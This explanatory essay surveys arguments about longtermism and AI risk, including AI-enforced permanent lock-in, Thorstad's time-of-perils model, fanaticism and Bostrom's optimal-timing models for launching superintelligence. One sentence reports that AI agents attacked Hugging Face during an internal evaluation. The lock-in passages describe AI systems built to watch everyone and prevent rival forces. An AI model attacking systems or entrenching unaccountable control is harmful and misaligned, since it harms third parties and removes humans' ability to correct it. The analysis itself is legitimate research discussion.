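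A lasting institution must first preserve its goals. It could store a whole digital mind and ask it about new cases, whereas a written constitution leaves later generations to argue about what its drafters meant. Keeping several copies would protect the data from corruption. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. These odds hold only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep the copies far apart and repair them regularly.

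The institution must also keep pursuing those goals, which is harder to guarantee because an AI that learns about the world might gradually change its values. For important decisions, the institution could restart an unchanged version of the AI, or ask many versions with different experiences and follow the majority. As a last resort, it could forbid philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress.

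Finally, a lasting institution must survive attack. If it began with unchallenged military and economic power, it could make enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and stop them from building rival forces. Finnveden and colleagues think this could work for at least millions of years. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about storing information and resisting attack than about aligning the AI and preventing its values from drifting.

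These claims are about what would be possible, and Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly whether anyone would want permanent lock-in. Some rulers would, and others might build stable institutions just to protect themselves from the rapid change that AI brings. Lock-in could also happen gradually, with each generation making the system a little harder to alter. If the chance of lock-in were 1% per century, it would be 99% likely to happen within 46,000 years.

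Lock-in could be good, for example if it permanently protected basic rights. A society could also lock in only a decision procedure, such as democratic voting, and leave the decisions themselves open. If most people would reach similar values after enough reflection, early choices might make little difference to the long-run future.

Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument, and in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* explains in much more detail how lock-in could work, but does not cover which actions today would lead to a better outcome. For instance, campaigning for a powerful international AI agency might prevent a dictatorship or create the means for one.

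### If the danger never passes

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count and that expected value is the right guide. He then shows that a high risk of extinction can weaken the case for reducing it. Let *v* be the value of a century of human existence and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. If both stay constant, the expected value of the future is:

v × (1 − r) / r

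If existential risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is four centuries. Eliminating only this century's risk would raise it to five. If the risk is 0.1% per century, doing so would raise the value from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases because humanity faces the usual risk again once the safe century ends.

This greatly changes the value of the one-in-a-million reduction. At 10 billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20%, it is worth about 50,000 lives, which is more than 8,000 but far less than 10^17. At a constant risk of 0.1%, it is worth 10 million lives.

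Assuming that later centuries are more valuable strengthens the case for reducing extinction risk much less when that risk is high. If each century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 of today's centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 when it is 0.2%. The larger figure therefore depends on a level of risk that most people who worry about extinction think is too low. Reducing the risk in every future century at once also adds little when risk is high. If all centuries are equally valuable, permanently cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth just over half a century.

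Reducing this century's risk is extremely valuable only if humanity is living through a temporary "time of perils", after which the risk falls sharply. The next table gives Thorstad's figures for the value, in centuries of human existence, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
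|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, whatever people do now.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall. People may grow wiser, but he sees no sign of a change large enough to make the risk many times smaller. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020, but technology creates much of the danger, and safety research can create more. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Colonies on Mars would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

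In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. That is a large omission for the argument about AI, because an institution of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe could do this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that after this century the risk falls to one in a million per century. That chance alone makes the cut in risk from 20% to 18% worth about 200 centuries. But an institution strong enough to prevent every later catastrophe might also stop people from ever replacing it.

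*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving even one million years is less than one in 10^434. That much confidence in extinction is hard to justify, so a reasonable person should give some weight to the risk falling. But Beckstead's point does not help if the risk has always been tiny, because there would then be hardly any risk to remove, even with a long future to protect.

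### Whether this century is special

MacAskill, though a leading longtermist, has argued that we probably do not live at the "hinge of history", the most influential time there will ever be. If humanity lasts a million years, it will last 10,000 centuries, and a century picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. To raise that chance to about 50% for this century, we would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely if this century is the hinge as if it is not. The feeling of living at a turning point is much weaker evidence, because people in many ages have had it.

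If later generations will have more influence and know better how to use it, longtermists should perhaps save money and build institutions for them instead of spending everything on AI now.

One reply is that all centuries should not start with equal chances. Extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once, and it ends the influence of everyone who comes later. If each century has a 1% chance of such an event, provided it has not happened yet, the chance that it happens in the *n*th century from now is:

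0.01 × 0.99^(n − 1)

This gives the present century a 1% chance, a hundred times as high as 1 in 10,000.

Our time is also observably unusual, for example in how fast the economy is growing. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would become 10^86 times as large, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Growth this fast must therefore be rare over the whole of history. If it could last for at most 100 of the 10,000 centuries, and the hinge had to be one of those 100, each would again have a 1 in 100 chance of being the hinge.

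The two replies show that the starting probability of this being the most influential century is low enough that we would need good evidence about AI to overcome it, but not so low that no realistic evidence could. They don't show that this century is probably the most influential. The argument for working on AI doesn't require that, however. If AI poses a serious risk of extinction in the next twenty years, saving resources for wiser descendants is a poor plan, even if those descendants would have had more influence.

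### Small probabilities and people who may never exist

Maximising expected value can lead to choices that look absurd. A one in 10^20 chance of creating 10^38 lives has an expected value of 10^18 lives, so by this standard it is better than a guarantee of saving all 8 billion people alive today. Critics call this willingness to give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a huge one "fanaticism".

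Longtermists can reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny, since even the sceptical superforecasters in the persuasion tournament put extinction from AI at 0.38%. But one donor or researcher may change that chance by only one in a million or less. Ignoring all effects below some threshold would not be a good solution. If 1,000 researchers each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by 0.1 percentage points, but if they all ignored effects that small, none of them would count this as a reason to do the work.

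Suspicion is more reasonable when both the probability and the size of the benefit are guesses. Engineers can estimate from records how often a seat belt saves a life, but nobody has data on how often a research grant leads to humans settling the galaxy.

Shulman and Thornley object in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the longtermist argument would justify too much if a democratic government adopted it. If 10^23 future lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by about one in 12 trillion has the same expected value as saving everyone now alive. A government that followed this reasoning could impose almost any burden on its citizens to reduce the risk by an amount too small to measure.

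Other critics deny that people who may never exist have any claim on us. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction would then be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but the missing generations would not make it worse. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person on average, a harm he put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease.

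The view has a difficulty of its own. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer, even though the child does not yet exist. If the misery in a possible life counts against creating it, defenders of the view have to explain why the happiness in one doesn't count in favour.

A more technical objection is that value may not add up. An average utilitarian, for instance, cares about how well lives go on average and not how many there are. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, reply that the past and present already contain an immense population, including quintillions of animals. Suppose there are B lives with average well-being *a*, and someone adds N lives with well-being *w*. The average rises by:

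N × (w − a) / (B + N)

When B is much larger than N, doubling N almost doubles the rise in the average. Even someone who cares only about the average should then value additional lives roughly in proportion to their number, as long as those lives are better than the existing average. The reply works less well for Bostrom's largest futures, in which N could exceed B.

### The case from people alive today

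Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they ignore the distant future. Regulators already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If people will each pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, a million of them will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is typical in the United States.

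At $10 million per life saved, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction is worth $3.4 billion to the 340 million people in the United States. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per person. Neither figure counts people in other countries or anyone not yet born. The calculation does not show that any particular AI programme would reduce the risk by that much, but a government can ask for evidence that it would, as it does for the benefits of a road or a vaccine.

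This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the longtermist argument does. It can justify treating AI safety as one of the best uses of public money, but not as more important than everything else, and it gives governments a reason to stop when reducing the risk further costs too much. Both arguments support the same action as long as there are still cheap, effective measures to take.

In a 2024 paper summarised in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

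A simpler example shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth 5 units today, and AI would raise everyone's income tenfold if it did not kill them. If every doubling of income adds 0.7 units, a year of life would be worth 7.3 units, and people should accept a risk of death of up to about 32%. If the first doubling adds 0.5 units and each later one adds half as much as the last, a year would be worth only 5.9 units, and the acceptable risk falls to 15%. If income rose a hundredfold instead, the acceptable risk would be 48% under the first assumption and 17% under the second. Under the second assumption, no amount of wealth could justify a risk above one in six.

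Longer lives can change this result, because more healthy years may stay valuable even when more consumption does not. Bostrom reports Jones's finding that people should tolerate a much higher total risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only people who already exist.

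In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, developing it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. This limit depends on the huge gain in lifespan, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

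A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom's second model assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while about 2.5% of people die annually of other causes. If *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *s* is the rate at which the risk shrinks, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

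(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

The figures below come from putting his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 into this formula.

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

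Bostrom also tests other assumptions. Caring less about distant years and being averse to risk usually favour a later launch, while a large improvement in the quality of life favours an earlier one. Old or ill people have more to gain from speed than young, healthy people. He expects safety research to be most productive once developers can study a finished system, so he suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth": moving quickly until AGI exists, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

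Building AGI quickly and then pausing before deployment is dangerous because a system can cause harm before it is deployed, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during an internal evaluation. Such a pause also requires the leading company to be far enough ahead of its rivals, or the rivals to agree to it. Bostrom acknowledges that a badly designed pause could drive research underground, strengthen authoritarian controls or become a permanent ban.

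Medical progress without superintelligence could also undermine the case for hurrying. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would harm them less than a ten-year wait does now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström also reads the paper as a case for acceleration, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's position is more cautious. He warns in a preface to the online version that other important factors would affect the best date, and according to a reply in the comments on another posting,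 the paper's person-affecting view is not necessarily the correct one.

Two of Bostrom's papers show how much depends on whether future people count. In 2003, he judged that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point was worth more than 10 million years of delay. If only people alive today count, then with the death rates in his 2026 model, the same reduction from a low starting risk is worth only about five months of delay, because about 1% of people die in that time.

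Even longtermists should not delay launching AI forever, since a nuclear war or an engineered disease could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from launching AI, and is surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, waiting would improve the overall odds of survival only while each year of safety work lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.
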